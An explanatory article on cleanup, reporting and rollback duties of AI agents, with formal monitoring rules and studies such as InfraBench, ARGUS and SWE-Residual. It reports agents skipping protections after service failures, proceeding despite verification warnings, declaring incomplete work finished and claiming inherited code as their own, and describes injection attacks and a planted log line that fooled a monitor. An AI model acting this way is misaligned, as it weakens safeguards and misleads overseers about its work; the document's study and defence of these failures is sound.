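# Post-task duties of AI agents: cleanup, reporting and rollback

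## What an agent owes after it acts, and how the duty can fail

An AI agent, such as a coding assistant, is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a tool call (run this command, edit that file, send this message), reads the result and chooses again, until it ends the task or something stops it. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes the model its context, executes the tool calls, keeps the state of the run, and starts and ends runs. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) separates the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers, databases and other systems in which the agent acts.

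A tool call has a side effect if it changes something outside the model, in files, processes, accounts or other people's systems. Some side effects are the point of the task, and others are things the agent set up only to get the task done. Whatever remains in the environment when the run ends is its residual state. Much of that is harmless, and some of it is what the user wanted. But some of it causes problems, such as a working credential that nobody needs any more, or a changed system that a colleague doesn't yet know about. A post-task duty is an action that becomes due, later in the run or after it, because of something the agent did, and discharging the duty means performing that action.

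Liu lists forgotten state, mishandled credentials and premature task completion among the failures that persisted as models grew stronger. Liu supports this with benchmark figures, but they are overall success rates, several from GPT-4 systems, and none counts leftover keys or processes. The InfraBench experiments did measure how often agents leave cleanup undone.

### A schema change and its four duties

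Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a column for delivery notes to the orders database. This changes the database's schema, the definition of its tables and columns. The agent cannot reach the database from where it runs, so it asks the cloud provider for a temporary key and starts a tunnel, a background process that carries an encrypted connection through an intermediate machine. It then stages the change by writing the new schema to a holding area, where it has no effect on live orders until somebody applies it. Someone other than the developer owns the database, and the owner's other programs read the same table.

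By this point the agent must revoke the key, close the tunnel, apply or withdraw the staged change, and tell the owner which it did.

A full statement of such a duty has six parts. For the key they might read:

1. The event that creates the duty: the cloud provider issues the key at the agent's request.
2. The action: revoke that key, and no other key in the account.
3. The bearer, the party that must perform the action: for the moment, the agent.
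4. The deadline: the end of the run, or one hour after the provider issues the key, whichever comes first.
5. The evidence of discharge: the provider's own list of active keys no longer contains it.
6. What follows if the deadline passes and the key still works: the provider disables it, say, and a security engineer gets an alert.

An instruction such as "clean up after yourself" states the action vaguely, implies who must do it, and leaves the other four parts unspecified. Without a deadline, the agent can never breach the duty, because an agent that has not revoked the key might still do so later. Without agreed evidence, the agent's final statement that everything is tidy has to serve as proof. The event that creates the duty is easy to overlook, but it keeps the duty from arising where it should not. If the agent had found and used a key that the developer works with every day, it would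 have no duty to revoke that key, and deleting it would do damage.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that permission to use something can bring later duties predates language-model agents. It comes from usage control, a branch of access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. A traditional access-control system checks a request only once, before granting it. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) extended the check over the whole period of use, so that a system could withdraw access midway. It also added obligations, things that somebody has to do, to the usual rules about who the user is.

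Duties can apply before, during or after use. In Park and Sandhu's examples, a reader may have to fill in some personal details before opening a company's white paper, and a member of a site may have to keep watching certain advertisements while logged in. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) gives an example of a duty after use, in which a marketing company may download people's data on condition that it deletes the data within ten days.

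The 2004 model does not provide for that deletion. It defines obligations as requirements to perform "before or during a usage exercise", although Akaichi and Kirrane's summary of Park and Sandhu says the system ensures that users meet obligations before, during and after access. After use, the model only updates records. For example, a music library that charges a dollar an hour adds the playing time to the member's usage log as each play ends. A lecture slide by Sandhu marks decisions after use "N/A".

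The gap follows from how the model works. Each obligation is an input to a decision, either to grant a request or to let the use continue, and no such decision remains once the use is over. (A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot make one happen.) Park and Sandhu noticed longer-term duties, such as a monthly evaluation report that a subscriber must file to keep using a digital library, but put them outside the core model. They also left out what they call "duties", which an organisation assigns to people whether or not anyone has asked to use anything. Post-task duties here differ from both because they exist only when the agent has done something.

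Katt, Zhang, Breu and colleagues extended the model in *A general obligation model and continuity* (2008), which Schütte and Brost credit in *LUCON* (2018) with introducing obligations after use. According to Hariri's thesis on usage control, the original model relied on the requesting user to perform an obligation. The 2008 version lets the policy engine, the software that enforces the rules, perform one itself, for instance by sending a notification or deleting a file when the session ends. It also distinguishes trusted obligations, which are system actions that need no check, from untrusted ones, which somebody must verify. The evidence a duty requires therefore depends on who or what performs it. The exemption for system actions is generous, because a deletion job can wrongly report success, just as a person can.

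Other work in the same literature used "obligation" differently. Akaichi and Kirrane report that both Bettini and colleagues and Pretschner and colleagues use "provision" for an activity that must happen before access and "obligation" for one that must happen afterwards. Every obligation in this sense is a duty about the future, which may be why the two models are hard to tell apart in summaries.

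*Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (Dam, Krimbacher and Neumaier, 2023) presents machine-readable terms for companies that exchange transport data, including a duty that applies after use. In one policy, a data provider lets a consumer read a file, and the consumer must delete it before 10 July 2023. The policy specifies the action, who must take it and the deadline, but no consequence for missing the deadline. The paper classes deletion as something a provider can detect after the fact but cannot enforce in advance. Because the information about deletion comes from the consumer or a third party, the provider may have to rely on the consumer's own word when judging whether the consumer complied.

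This is harder to apply to an agent than to the marketing company, which still exists on the tenth day. An agent's run may last four minutes, and after it ends, no model is reading results or choosing tool calls.

### Four ways for the run to end

In the schema example, the agent may finish with all four duties fulfilled, or it may mark the task complete without having made the calls that some duty required. The developer may stop the run by pressing a button, or the harness may stop it at a step limit. Liu found such a limit in every harness under review, so a forced stop is an ordinary event. The run may also crash because the harness process or the machine it runs on fails.

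The table below covers the case where only the agent has the duty and the stop or crash comes after the agent has staged the change but before it has cleaned anything up.

| Duty | Agent finishes properly | Agent finishes but forgets | Outside stop | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the key | Discharged | Lost if forgotten; the key still opens the database | Lost; the key still works | Lost; the record of which key it was may be gone too |
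| Close the tunnel | Discharged | Lost if forgotten; the process keeps running | Lost; a separate background process can outlive the agent | Lost; the tunnel closes only if its own machine went down |
| Apply or withdraw the staged change | Discharged | Lost if forgotten; someone may later apply it by mistake | Lost; the change sits in the holding area | Lost; the change may be only half written |
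| Tell the owner | Discharged | Lost if forgotten; the owner has no reason to ask | Lost; the developer may know of the stop, the owner does not | Lost; possibly nobody knows yet that the run ended |

A stop or a crash at that moment loses everything. Forgetting can be partial, as when an agent revokes the key but leaves the tunnel open. It is also harder to notice. Somebody will probably investigate after a crash, but if the agent forgets to close the tunnel, the run can look successful because the new column is there and the tests pass.

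If the tunnel in the table ran on the machine that failed, the failure closed it. Everyone wanted it closed, but this was luck, because nobody carried out the duty to close it. A design that relied on this would break as soon as someone moved the tunnel to another machine.

The four duties also depend on one another, which the table doesn't show. The agent needs the tunnel and the key to reach the database and withdraw the staged change, so it should apply or withdraw the change first, then close the tunnel, then revoke the key. Revoking the key first, because it looks like the most urgent item, can leave the agent unable to remove the staged change. The message to the owner has to wait until the agent has applied or withdrawn the change, since before then there is nothing definite to report. If the agent stops halfway through the cleanup, some duties will be done and others not, and the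 record may not show which.

### What the agent, the harness and the service can do afterwards

A person can always hold a duty. The three other candidates differ in what information they have and what they can still do after the run ends.

The agent is best placed to know what the key is for during the run, when its context contains the developer's request. The request shows why the key exists and gives some idea of whether anyone still needs it. After the run ends, the agent can do nothing. A new run could finish the remaining duties, but only if something starts it and gives it a list of them.

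The harness executes the tool calls, so it can log every one of them, and Liu wants harnesses designed so that this record survives the run. Harnesses may also offer hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points such as the end of a session. A hook could close the tunnel after the agent has stopped. But the log can be hard to interpret. If the agent ran a script that created the key, the log shows the script and perhaps some output, but it may not show that a key now exists or what it was for. A crash can also take down the harness along with the agent, and then no hook runs until something restarts the harness.

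The service is whatever system holds the resource, such as the cloud provider for the key or the database for the staged change. It normally keeps running if the agent stops or crashes. It can have exact records of its own resource, such as when it issued the key and when someone last used it, and it can disable the key without help. But an idle key doesn't show the provider whether the agent has finished or is waiting on a forty-minute test. The service also controls only its own resource. The provider can cancel the key, but it can't close the tunnel if that is a process on the developer's laptop.

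The duty to tell the owner fits this scheme least well, because no service holds the owner's knowledge as a resource. A harness could send a fixed notice that a run touched the orders table, but the owner would have to learn from another source what the agent changed and whether their other programs will still work after the change.

### Undoing, expiring and repeating

Rollback means returning a system to an acceptable earlier condition. One way is to restore a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of some state. If the harness saved the schema before the agent changed it, restoring the copy removes the new column. But a checkpoint covers only what was saved in it, so restoring the schema will not unsend a message to the owner. For that the agent needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing the fact that it happened. Cancelling a booking is the usual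 example. Here, the agent would send a second message correcting the first.

A lease is a grant of access that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. If the provider issues the temporary key on a one-hour lease, the key stops working after an hour, whatever has happened to the agent. An agent that is still working also loses access if it has not renewed the lease.

An action is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. "Make sure that key 17 is revoked" is idempotent, but "Revoke the newest key" is not, because a second attempt would revoke somebody else's key. This matters after an interruption, when nobody can tell whether the first attempt went through and the safe course is to try again. Liu allows an interrupted run to resume only if tools that change shared state can be replayed without duplicating their side effects, because otherwise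 an interruption followed by a retry can corrupt that state without any visible error.

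## Writing the duty as a rule that software can check

A person can read the six-part statement of the key duty and judge whether somebody has met it. A monitor, meaning a program that reads a log of events and reports whether a rule holds, needs the rule in a formal language. Temporal logic suits this because it adds "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In words, the rule is: whenever the provider creates a key, somebody revokes that key within T minutes. In symbols:

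□ ∀k ( created(k) → ◇≤T revoked(k) )

The square □ means "at every moment" and ∀k means "for every key k". The diamond ◇≤T means "now or at some moment in the next T minutes". Because k appears on both sides of the arrow, revoking key 18 does not fulfill the duty for key 17. The rule does not specify who bears the duty, so a revocation by the agent, the harness or the provider satisfies it.

### Pending, satisfied or violated

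Suppose the provider creates key 17 at 10:00, T is 30 minutes, and the agent's run ends at 10:12 with the key still active.

| Time | Event | Verdict on key 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The provider creates key 17 | Pending |
| 10:12 | The run ends | Pending |
| 10:20, in one continuation | The harness revokes key 17 | Satisfied |
| Just after 10:30, in another | None | Violated |

At 10:12 the duty could still be met or breached, so a correct monitor can only return "pending". If the monitor shuts down with the agent, that verdict never changes. The monitor has to run for another 18 minutes, and during that time it needs the provider's log, because the harness may record nothing after the run. It also needs a clock, because the breach at 10:30 is the absence of an event. A monitor that runs only when new log entries arrive could leave the verdict at "pending" all night.

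The deadline could instead be the end of the run. Then the verdict is already "violated" at 10:12. But this works only if something records the end of the run, which a crash may prevent. The duty in the schema example used both deadlines, whichever came first, so that the time limit still applies if the end of the run isn't recorded.

Without a deadline, no finite log can show a breach, since the next entry could still be the revocation. Logicians call such a rule a liveness property. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines it as a property that some continuation can still satisfy, whatever has happened so far. Its example is a robot's duty to rescue a person who has fallen into the water and cannot climb out, but who does not drown. No finite delay breaches that duty. With the 30-minute deadline added, a finite log can show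 a breach of the key rule.

Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control*, read obligations in general as liveness properties. They mention real-time deadlines, such as a payment due before the end of the month, but leave them out of their formalism. They also distinguish a strict reading of a duty, under which the required action itself must occur, from a weak one, under which the duty also ends if the condition behind it disappears. For example, a borrower who clears a loan with an extra payment no longer owes the instalments. The weak reading seems right for the key, because an expired key needs no revocation. The strict reading is safer for the message to the database owner, who may want to hear about a staged change even if the agent has since withdrawn it.

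### What a refusing monitor cannot do

A monitor that only watches can report a breach, but it needs some control over what happens to prevent one. Many guards for agents allow or refuse tool calls. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) calls the general scheme suppression enforcement, in which the monitor can remove actions from a program's execution but cannot add any.

*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, refuses a tool call unless the calls so far, including the new one, form the beginning of a sequence that the policy allows. A policy could allow the sequence "create the key, use it, revoke it". Once the agent has created the key, its log is a valid beginning of that sequence. If the agent then stops without revoking the key, the engine receives no further call that it could refuse.

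*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent complies only if its log satisfies the specification after every step. Taken literally, this test would forbid creating the key at all, because the log contains no revocation at that moment. The paper's specification language has an "After" predicate, but both worked examples concern what must already be true when the agent acts. The agent must identify a customer before opening an order, and it may send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. The approach works well for rules like these, and conformance on customer-service tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

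Some monitors can carry out a required action as well as block a forbidden one. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) separates actions that an enforcer can suppress from actions that it can cause. An enforcer can cause the erasure of personal data once the system gives it an interface for deleting particular items. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that inserts a missing event just before the clock tick at which it would be too late. Such an enforcer could wait until 10:29 and then revoke key 17 if the agent had not. The duty would then belong to the enforcer, and the agent would only have had the first chance to fulfill it. The enforcer would also need a credential that can revoke keys, and somebody would have to protect that credential.

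### Making completion wait for the cleanup

The usual way around the limit is to withhold something the agent needs until it fulfills the duty. Méry and Merz discuss a user who must change a password regularly. The system has to allow login, because the user can't change the password without it, but after that it could refuse everything except the password change.

For an agent, the harness can withhold the completed status or the next task. The rule for key 17 and all the others then becomes:

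□ ∀k ( complete ∧ ◆created(k) → ◆revoked(k) )

The filled diamond ◆ means "at some earlier moment". The duty about the future is now a condition on the past, which a monitor can enforce by refusing the call that marks the task complete until the log contains a revocation for every key the agent obtained. A developer can install this check as a hook that runs when the agent tries to finish.

Withholding the completion status helps when the agent forgets a duty, but it does nothing after a crash or an outside stop, because the agent never asks to complete. It is also weak when the agent doesn't need the status. For example, withholding it has no effect if the developer reads "the column is in place" and closes the window, or if there is no next task.

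Timing causes other failures. An agent that works for three hours with a live key doesn't reach the check until the work is over, so the condition also needs the 30-minute rule. Some duties fall due long after the work is done. If the database owner has a week to accept the staged change, for example, the harness must either keep the task open all week or release it early. And if the provider's revocation service is down, the agent cannot revoke the key. It may keep trying until it reaches its step limit and is forced to stop, which the condition does not cover.

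### Five rules replayed over recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how rules of this general kind perform on real agent logs. It used metric first-order temporal logic, in which a rule can refer to particular things, such as key k ("first-order"), and set time limits ("metric"). The study replayed published logs from existing benchmarks instead of running agents. One benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether planted text, in an email for example, can divert an agent from its task. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a series of tool calls that look harmless until the last one.

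The study calls its five rules obligations. Each covers one class of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or configuration. The first one reads:

□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆approved(a) )

The rule requires an approval earlier in the log, and the other four rules have the same form. A script sorted tool calls into the classes by keywords in their names, and MonPoly, an existing monitor, checked the result. In one STAC log, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool that confirms deletions and then deleted data. The confirmation counted as an approval, so the monitor raised no alarm.

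The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks, or 71.8%. In AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because the user wanted to pay people in those tasks. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules to pick out runs for human review, and advise against using them to block calls.

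They trace most of the false alarms to the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, and only 6 of the STAC attacks do. The AgentDojo user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything during the run. Without approvals to find, each rule only detects a type of action, which a list of keywords could do as well. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a simulated user, where 52.5% of the recorded conversations contain the user's permission before a call that changes something.

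More specific rules did better. One that flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data cut false alarms on the banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, though detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. But when the researchers planted a single line formatted like an account entry, 94% of the 403 flagged runs passed as safe. Accepting only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made stopped the tested attack without reducing detection. The rule about revoking keys has the same weakness. A monitor should record "revoked" only when the provider answers a revocation call or its list of keys confirms the revocation, not when a line in the log merely looks like one.

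Every rule in the study judges a call by what came before it. This includes the three timed rules, which the researchers tried on logs they wrote themselves. One allows an export only if consent is less than 24 hours old, so the monitor passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one at 48 hours. The logic could still catch an overdue duty if the monitor received regular clock ticks and checked this condition at each one:

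tick ∧ ◆>30 created(k) ∧ ¬◆revoked(k)

That is, the clock has ticked, somebody created key k more than 30 minutes ago, and nobody has revoked it. So the language can express the duty, at least for the key. But the rule can't be checked against the recorded logs, because none of them has timestamps and each stops when the run does. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the object acted on and the session. That would supply the timing, but the monitor would still need entries from after the run, and for a key those would have to come from the provider.

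### ARGUS: requirements that survive a change of plan

A rule can also fail because the agent changes its plan. Suppose an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and the scanner is down. The agent looks for another way to finish the task, finds an upload tool that works, and uploads the report without the scan. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often this happens and built ARGUS to prevent it.

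The researchers first ran seven models on twelve tasks involving files, uploads and database queries, for a total of 756 runs. Agents often skipped the protective step even when every service worked, in 84 of 251 such runs. When the researchers made the protective service fail, agents dropped the protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with failures at random points. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a check on the result would have found nothing wrong. A further 1,296 runs varied how the failure was reported to the agent. In 68 of them the agent carried on with an unprotected operation after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing, so telling an agent about an unmet requirement does not reliably stop it.

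ARGUS keeps the requirements outside the agent, in a component called the Security Obligation Manager. When the agent proposes an action, the manager does three things:

1. It looks up which requirements apply, using contracts that the operator of the system has written. An upload needs a successful scan and a valid authorisation, whichever tool performs it.
2. It collects evidence tied to the particular resource. A scan counts only for the exact file contents and destination it covered, and calling the scanner proves nothing if the scan failed.
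3. It works out which requirements still lack valid evidence. If the scanner fails after the agent has obtained authorisation, the authorisation stands and the scan remains outstanding. If the agent then edits the file, any earlier scan of it lapses.

Since the requirements come from the contracts and the proposed action, the agent cannot remove one by replanning. A second component, the Recovery Plan Validator, tests an alternative plan on copies of the files. It rejects a plan that modifies a file before backing it up, but would accept the same two operations in the other order. A third, the Effect Enforcement Controller, checks the requirements again immediately before each real operation and blocks the operation if any requirement is unmet.

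Ma and colleagues then compared agents with no guard, with a guard that only blocked, and with a guard that also suggested compliant ways to continue, over 864 runs. There were 97 losses of protection without a guard and none in the 576 guarded runs. They point out that a guard on every route should prevent every loss, so the result mainly shows that the guard worked in this test setting. The effect on task completion is more informative. When services failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with the blocking guard and 21 of 33 with the guard that also made suggestions.

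The last test used 448 scripted cases with no model choosing the steps. Half ran on the basic version of ARGUS and half on a version that rechecks the authority for an operation when it is executed. In 112 of each version's 224 cases, that authority was no longer valid, or ARGUS could no longer confirm it, by the time of the final operation. The basic version allowed all 112 of these operations, and the rechecking version refused all 112. A check on cleanup should likewise look at the provider's current list of keys when the agent asks to finish, instead of relying on an earlier result.

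ARGUS has no direct way to express the duty to revoke a key. Its obligations are conditions that must hold before an operation takes effect, and the manager works them out only when the agent proposes an operation. If the agent proposes nothing more after the provider creates the key, no check runs. An operator could register "mark the task complete" as a protected operation and require that none of the run's keys is still active. ARGUS would then supply good evidence for the completion check described earlier, but with the same gap after a crash. ARGUS also leaves work for someone when a step of a recovery plan fails, because the controller halts the remaining steps and reports partial execution but does not undo the steps already taken.

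### Policy languages with duties that fall due later

Several agent policy languages from 2025 and 2026 include duties that follow from an action. Gelfond and Lobo designed AOPL in 2008, and *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses it for planning agents. An AOPL policy can require an agent to perform an action, or to refrain from it, in a given state. "While the key is active, revoke it" would fit that form. A policy can also require an action that it forbids, a conflict that could easily arise if one rule required the agent to revoke keys and another barred it from administering them.

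*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants that instead removes the delay before a repair. Before the agent's drafted actions run, the system estimates the state they would produce. If that state would break a rule, the system immediately derives the actions that repair it. This suits repairs that can happen at once, but the agent still needs key 17 for its next twelve minutes of work, so an immediate repair would come too soon.

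Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check duties before anything runs. Their system extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence in which the model writes its whole plan as a short program before it calls any tool. One of their rules for a security team requires that every incident ticket the agent creates is later resolved or escalated:

AG ( create_ticket → AF ( resolve ∨ escalate ) )

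Here A means "on every path through the plan", G "always" and F "eventually". The checker examines the whole program, so it can find violations even though the rule has no deadline. If one path reaches the end without resolving or escalating the ticket, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, with a prompt for the model to repair the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan and seven unsafe variants, one for each of seven rules, and the checker rejected every unsafe variant. It also caught all four bad plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced from prompts designed to elicit them, including one that left a ticket open for the day shift. These tests are small and cover only plans. Even if a plan includes the call to resolve a ticket, the run can crash before reaching it, or the call can fail. The rule also specifies the tool but not the ticket, so a plan that opens two tickets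 and then resolves one would pass. The variable k in the key rule prevents that mistake.

The closest match to a post-task duty is in AgenticRei, a prototype presented in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that Rego and Cedar, two policy languages used in industry, have no construct for obligations. In its example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. When the agent makes the call, the policy engine permits it, and a component called the ObligationManager registers the duty with a deadline. The agent then receives the result of the call with the text of the duty added. If the deadline passes before the agent fulfills the duty, the ObligationManager triggers an escalation.

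Because the ObligationManager is outside the agent, it can keep counting after the run ends, provided that its host keeps running. The design covers the event, the action, the bearer, the deadline and the consequence, but the published rules are looser. The notification rule has no time limit. In a second example, a report that a payments agent must file with a US regulator, "within 15 days" appears only in a comment for human readers. That example includes an exemption that cancels the duty for certain customers. The key rule would need a similar exemption if a developer decided to keep a key.

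Joshi and colleagues say their system guarantees only that the duty arises, not that the agent will fulfill it. They report decision times of under 10 milliseconds but no trial of how often agents comply. They leave open what should count as evidence, but propose that the recipient's system issue a signed receipt that the monitor can check. A cloud provider could sign such a receipt for key 17, but no outside service can confirm that the tunnel has closed.

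## Cleanup left undone: the InfraBench experiments

Benchmarks for coding agents usually check only for the result the user asked for. To measure cleanup, researchers have to examine the system after the agent stops and compare it with the state it should be in. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repair and set up servers.

### How InfraBench grades the state an agent leaves

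InfraBench has 12 tasks, including restoring power to a machine, removing a crashed machine from a database cluster and setting up a distributed storage system. Gao and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness such as Claude Code or Cursor CLI, and gave each one three attempts at every task. The models include Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, but none from OpenAI. Before each attempt, the test system rebuilt the servers and planted the fault again, so nothing carried over from earlier attempts.

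The agent has full administrator rights during an attempt and typically gets 30 minutes. The test system then freezes the environment and runs a verifier, a program written for that task and meant to stay hidden from the agent. The verifier also runs if the agent crashes or runs out of time, so the results include some attempts that the agent did not choose to end.

The design provides for four kinds of check. For the schema change they would work roughly like this:

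1. The immediate check compares the system before and after the agent's work, and would confirm that the new column exists.
2. The live check keeps the system under load or tests it at intervals. It would catch a change that starts to slow down orders an hour later.
3. The restart check restarts the relevant services. A setting that the agent changed only in memory would disappear at this point.
4. The decommission check establishes that the system can return to its initial state, or that the resources the agent requested are gone. It would find the key and the tunnel.

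The decommission check comes closest to testing post-task duties. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the current tasks use the four checks unevenly, and they want later versions to cover decommissioning more fully.

### Three pass rates, and the two tasks behind the lowest

For their analysis, Gao and colleagues sorted the verifiers' individual checks into three groups, using keywords in the descriptions. Functional checks test whether the repair worked. Durability checks test whether it survives a restart or a fresh application of the configuration. Cleanup checks test for remaining traces of the incident, leftovers from installation or outdated settings.

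| Group | Checks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |
| Cleanup, Pelican task only | 1 of 54 | 1.9% |
| Cleanup, Slurm/Puppet task only | 188 of 432 | 43.5% |

All the cleanup results come from two of the twelve tasks, so Gao and colleagues warn against reading 38.9% as a general rate of cleanup failure. They describe it as a concrete weakness in this set of tasks. The three groups also contain different mixes of tasks, so the rates can't be read as following the same attempts through three stages.

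The combined rate depends heavily on how many cleanup checks each task has. Each task had 54 attempts, but the Slurm/Puppet task had eight cleanup checks per attempt and the Pelican task had one. If each task counted equally, the rate would be about 23%, though there is little reason to treat either figure as the correct one.

This task involves Slurm, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster, and Puppet, which keeps machines in line with a written configuration. Its cleanup checks look for leftover packaging files and for scheduler limits that have drifted from their proper values. But drifted configuration is the fault the agent was sent to repair. An agent that misses one of those limits has done an incomplete repair, which is different from failing to revoke a key it asked for. The 38.9% figure therefore mixes post-task duties with unfinished parts of the original job, and it doesn't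 cover temporary credentials.

All 18 configurations, including the strongest, left cleanup undone in at least one attempt. Fable 5 with Claude Code had the highest average score, 89.2%, and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

### The Pelican incident

Pelican is a platform that research institutions use to share data. The InfraBench task reproduces a real incident at a university computing center. Staff had rebuilt an origin, the server through which an institution offers its data. The new server's identity did not match the federation's registry, so clients could not reach the server.

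To complete the repair, the agent has to make the registry trust the new identity, restore the cache and routing services that depend on it, and close the incident, which a marker on the system shows as open. The verifier has 15 checks.

Some agents found a status field that read "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys behind it, so the outdated trust record that caused the problem remained. Others corrected the record but made a neighbouring machine unreachable, and the verifier could not retrieve data. The strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks. In those, the registry trusted the server and clients could retrieve data, but the incident was still marked as open.

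Although the agent did not create this marker, closing it counts as a post-task duty here because the agent's repair made it out of date. If the marker is left in place, a colleague on the next shift, for example, could easily waste time investigating a fault that no longer exists. Only one of the 54 attempts closed the incident. That attempt was by Grok 4.5, which left the marker in place in its other two.

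The scoring makes this omission expensive. If an agent failed one of 15 equally weighted checks, it would lose less than 7% of the score. Gao and colleagues instead weight each check by how rarely agents pass it:

w = (1 − p) + 0.1

Here p is the share of recorded attempts that passed. A check that every attempt passes has a weight of 0.1, while the marker check, with p = 1/54, has a weight of about 1.08. The formula serves its purpose of separating strong configurations from weak ones, but it does not measure how much harm an omission does. An unclosed marker, for example, is probably less harmful than an unreachable machine.

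### Did the agents forget, or did nobody tell them?

If the instructions told the agent to close the incident, it failed to follow them in 53 attempts. If they did not, the operator expected closure and a verifier that the agent could not see checked for it, but the agent had not been told to do it.

The wording that would decide the question would be in the agent's instruction file for Pelican, which the paper does not reproduce. The paper's task table summarises the job as "Reconcile federation identity and close incident state", but that summary is written for readers. The dataset page that Gao and colleagues published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, confirms that the agent sees the instruction file. The page lists six public task packages, which do not include Pelican or Slurm/Puppet.

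Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to a common mechanism: agents stop at a visible sign of success without checking what else they should do. Other results in the benchmark support this, clearly so for the agents that trusted the "approved" field. Another example is a storage task called Ceph Pool Degraded, where a hidden setting that slows recovery on a particular device can remain after the visible repairs. Hidden entries of this kind affected 15 of the 18 configurations. In both examples the unfinished work is part of the repair itself, so the agents could hardly have thought it was outside the job.

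Almost every attempt failed on the marker. Only 1 in 54 succeeded, across 18 configurations with three attempts each, while cleanup on the Slurm/Puppet task passed 44% of the time. Forgetting would normally vary from one attempt to the next, so such a low rate suggests a cause common to all the attempts. The instructions may never have mentioned the marker, or it may have been somewhere agents had no reason to look. Grok 4.5's single success shows that closing the incident was possible, but not that anyone had asked for it.

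Both explanations could be true. An agent may stop once the data flows because its instructions don't mention anything further. Rerunning the Pelican task with and without an explicit instruction to close the incident could distinguish the two explanations. If the instruction raised the pass rate to, say, 90%, the original failures would mostly be due to the duty being unstated. If the rate stayed near zero, forgetting or early stopping would be the better explanation.

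The remedy depends on whether the agent forgot the duty or was never told about it. A hook that checks for the marker before letting the agent finish would help an agent that forgets. It would also help one that was never told, but only if someone had written the duty into the hook, and that person could also have written it into the instructions.

### When the request is complete and agents still stop early

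Better evidence that agents stop early comes from a benchmark in which they did receive the requirements. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one agent inherits another's unfinished work. Two human reviewers checked each case and kept it only if the request and the hidden tests set consistent requirements, so unstated requirements are a much less likely explanation for work left undone.

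Li and colleagues first had three models attempt tasks from two existing benchmarks. DeepSWE has long programming tasks in code repositories, and Terminal-Bench has tasks involving a whole machine. The researchers kept the final state of a run if the agent had declared the work complete but the hidden tests still failed. This produced 198 starting states from 111 tasks. Most of the DeepSWE states were nearly right, with the median one passing 98.4% of its tests.

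Five other agents then received the original request and one of these states. They got no record of the first agent's work and no hint that it had failed. For comparison, each agent also attempted the same tasks from a clean start. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean start | DeepSWE, inherited work | Terminal-Bench, clean start | Terminal-Bench, inherited work |
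|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 71.4 | 36.5 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 38.1 | 14.3 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 42.9 | 20.6 |

Every agent did worse when most of the work was already there, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. The Terminal-Bench results cover only 21 tasks, so small differences between agents there mean little. But the drop is large for all five agents on both benchmarks, and it appears with leftovers from all three earlier models.

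In one run, for example, Gemini-3.8-Flash had to finish an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests. The agent read through the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without editing a file. In its final message, it claimed the package as its own work. When the same agent started from the clean repository, it passed all 11 hidden tests.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias: the agent lets the existing work define what remains to be done and does not go back to the request. Their measurements on DeepSWE support this fairly well. All the continuations inspected the inherited changes, so the agents had not overlooked them. Yet in 58.9% to 88.2% of failed continuations, depending on the agent, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Some files needed changes that the first agent had never made. Agents changed such files in 40.5%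 to 47.9% of runs from a clean start, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% after inheriting the work. The agents that inherited the work had often opened these files without changing them.

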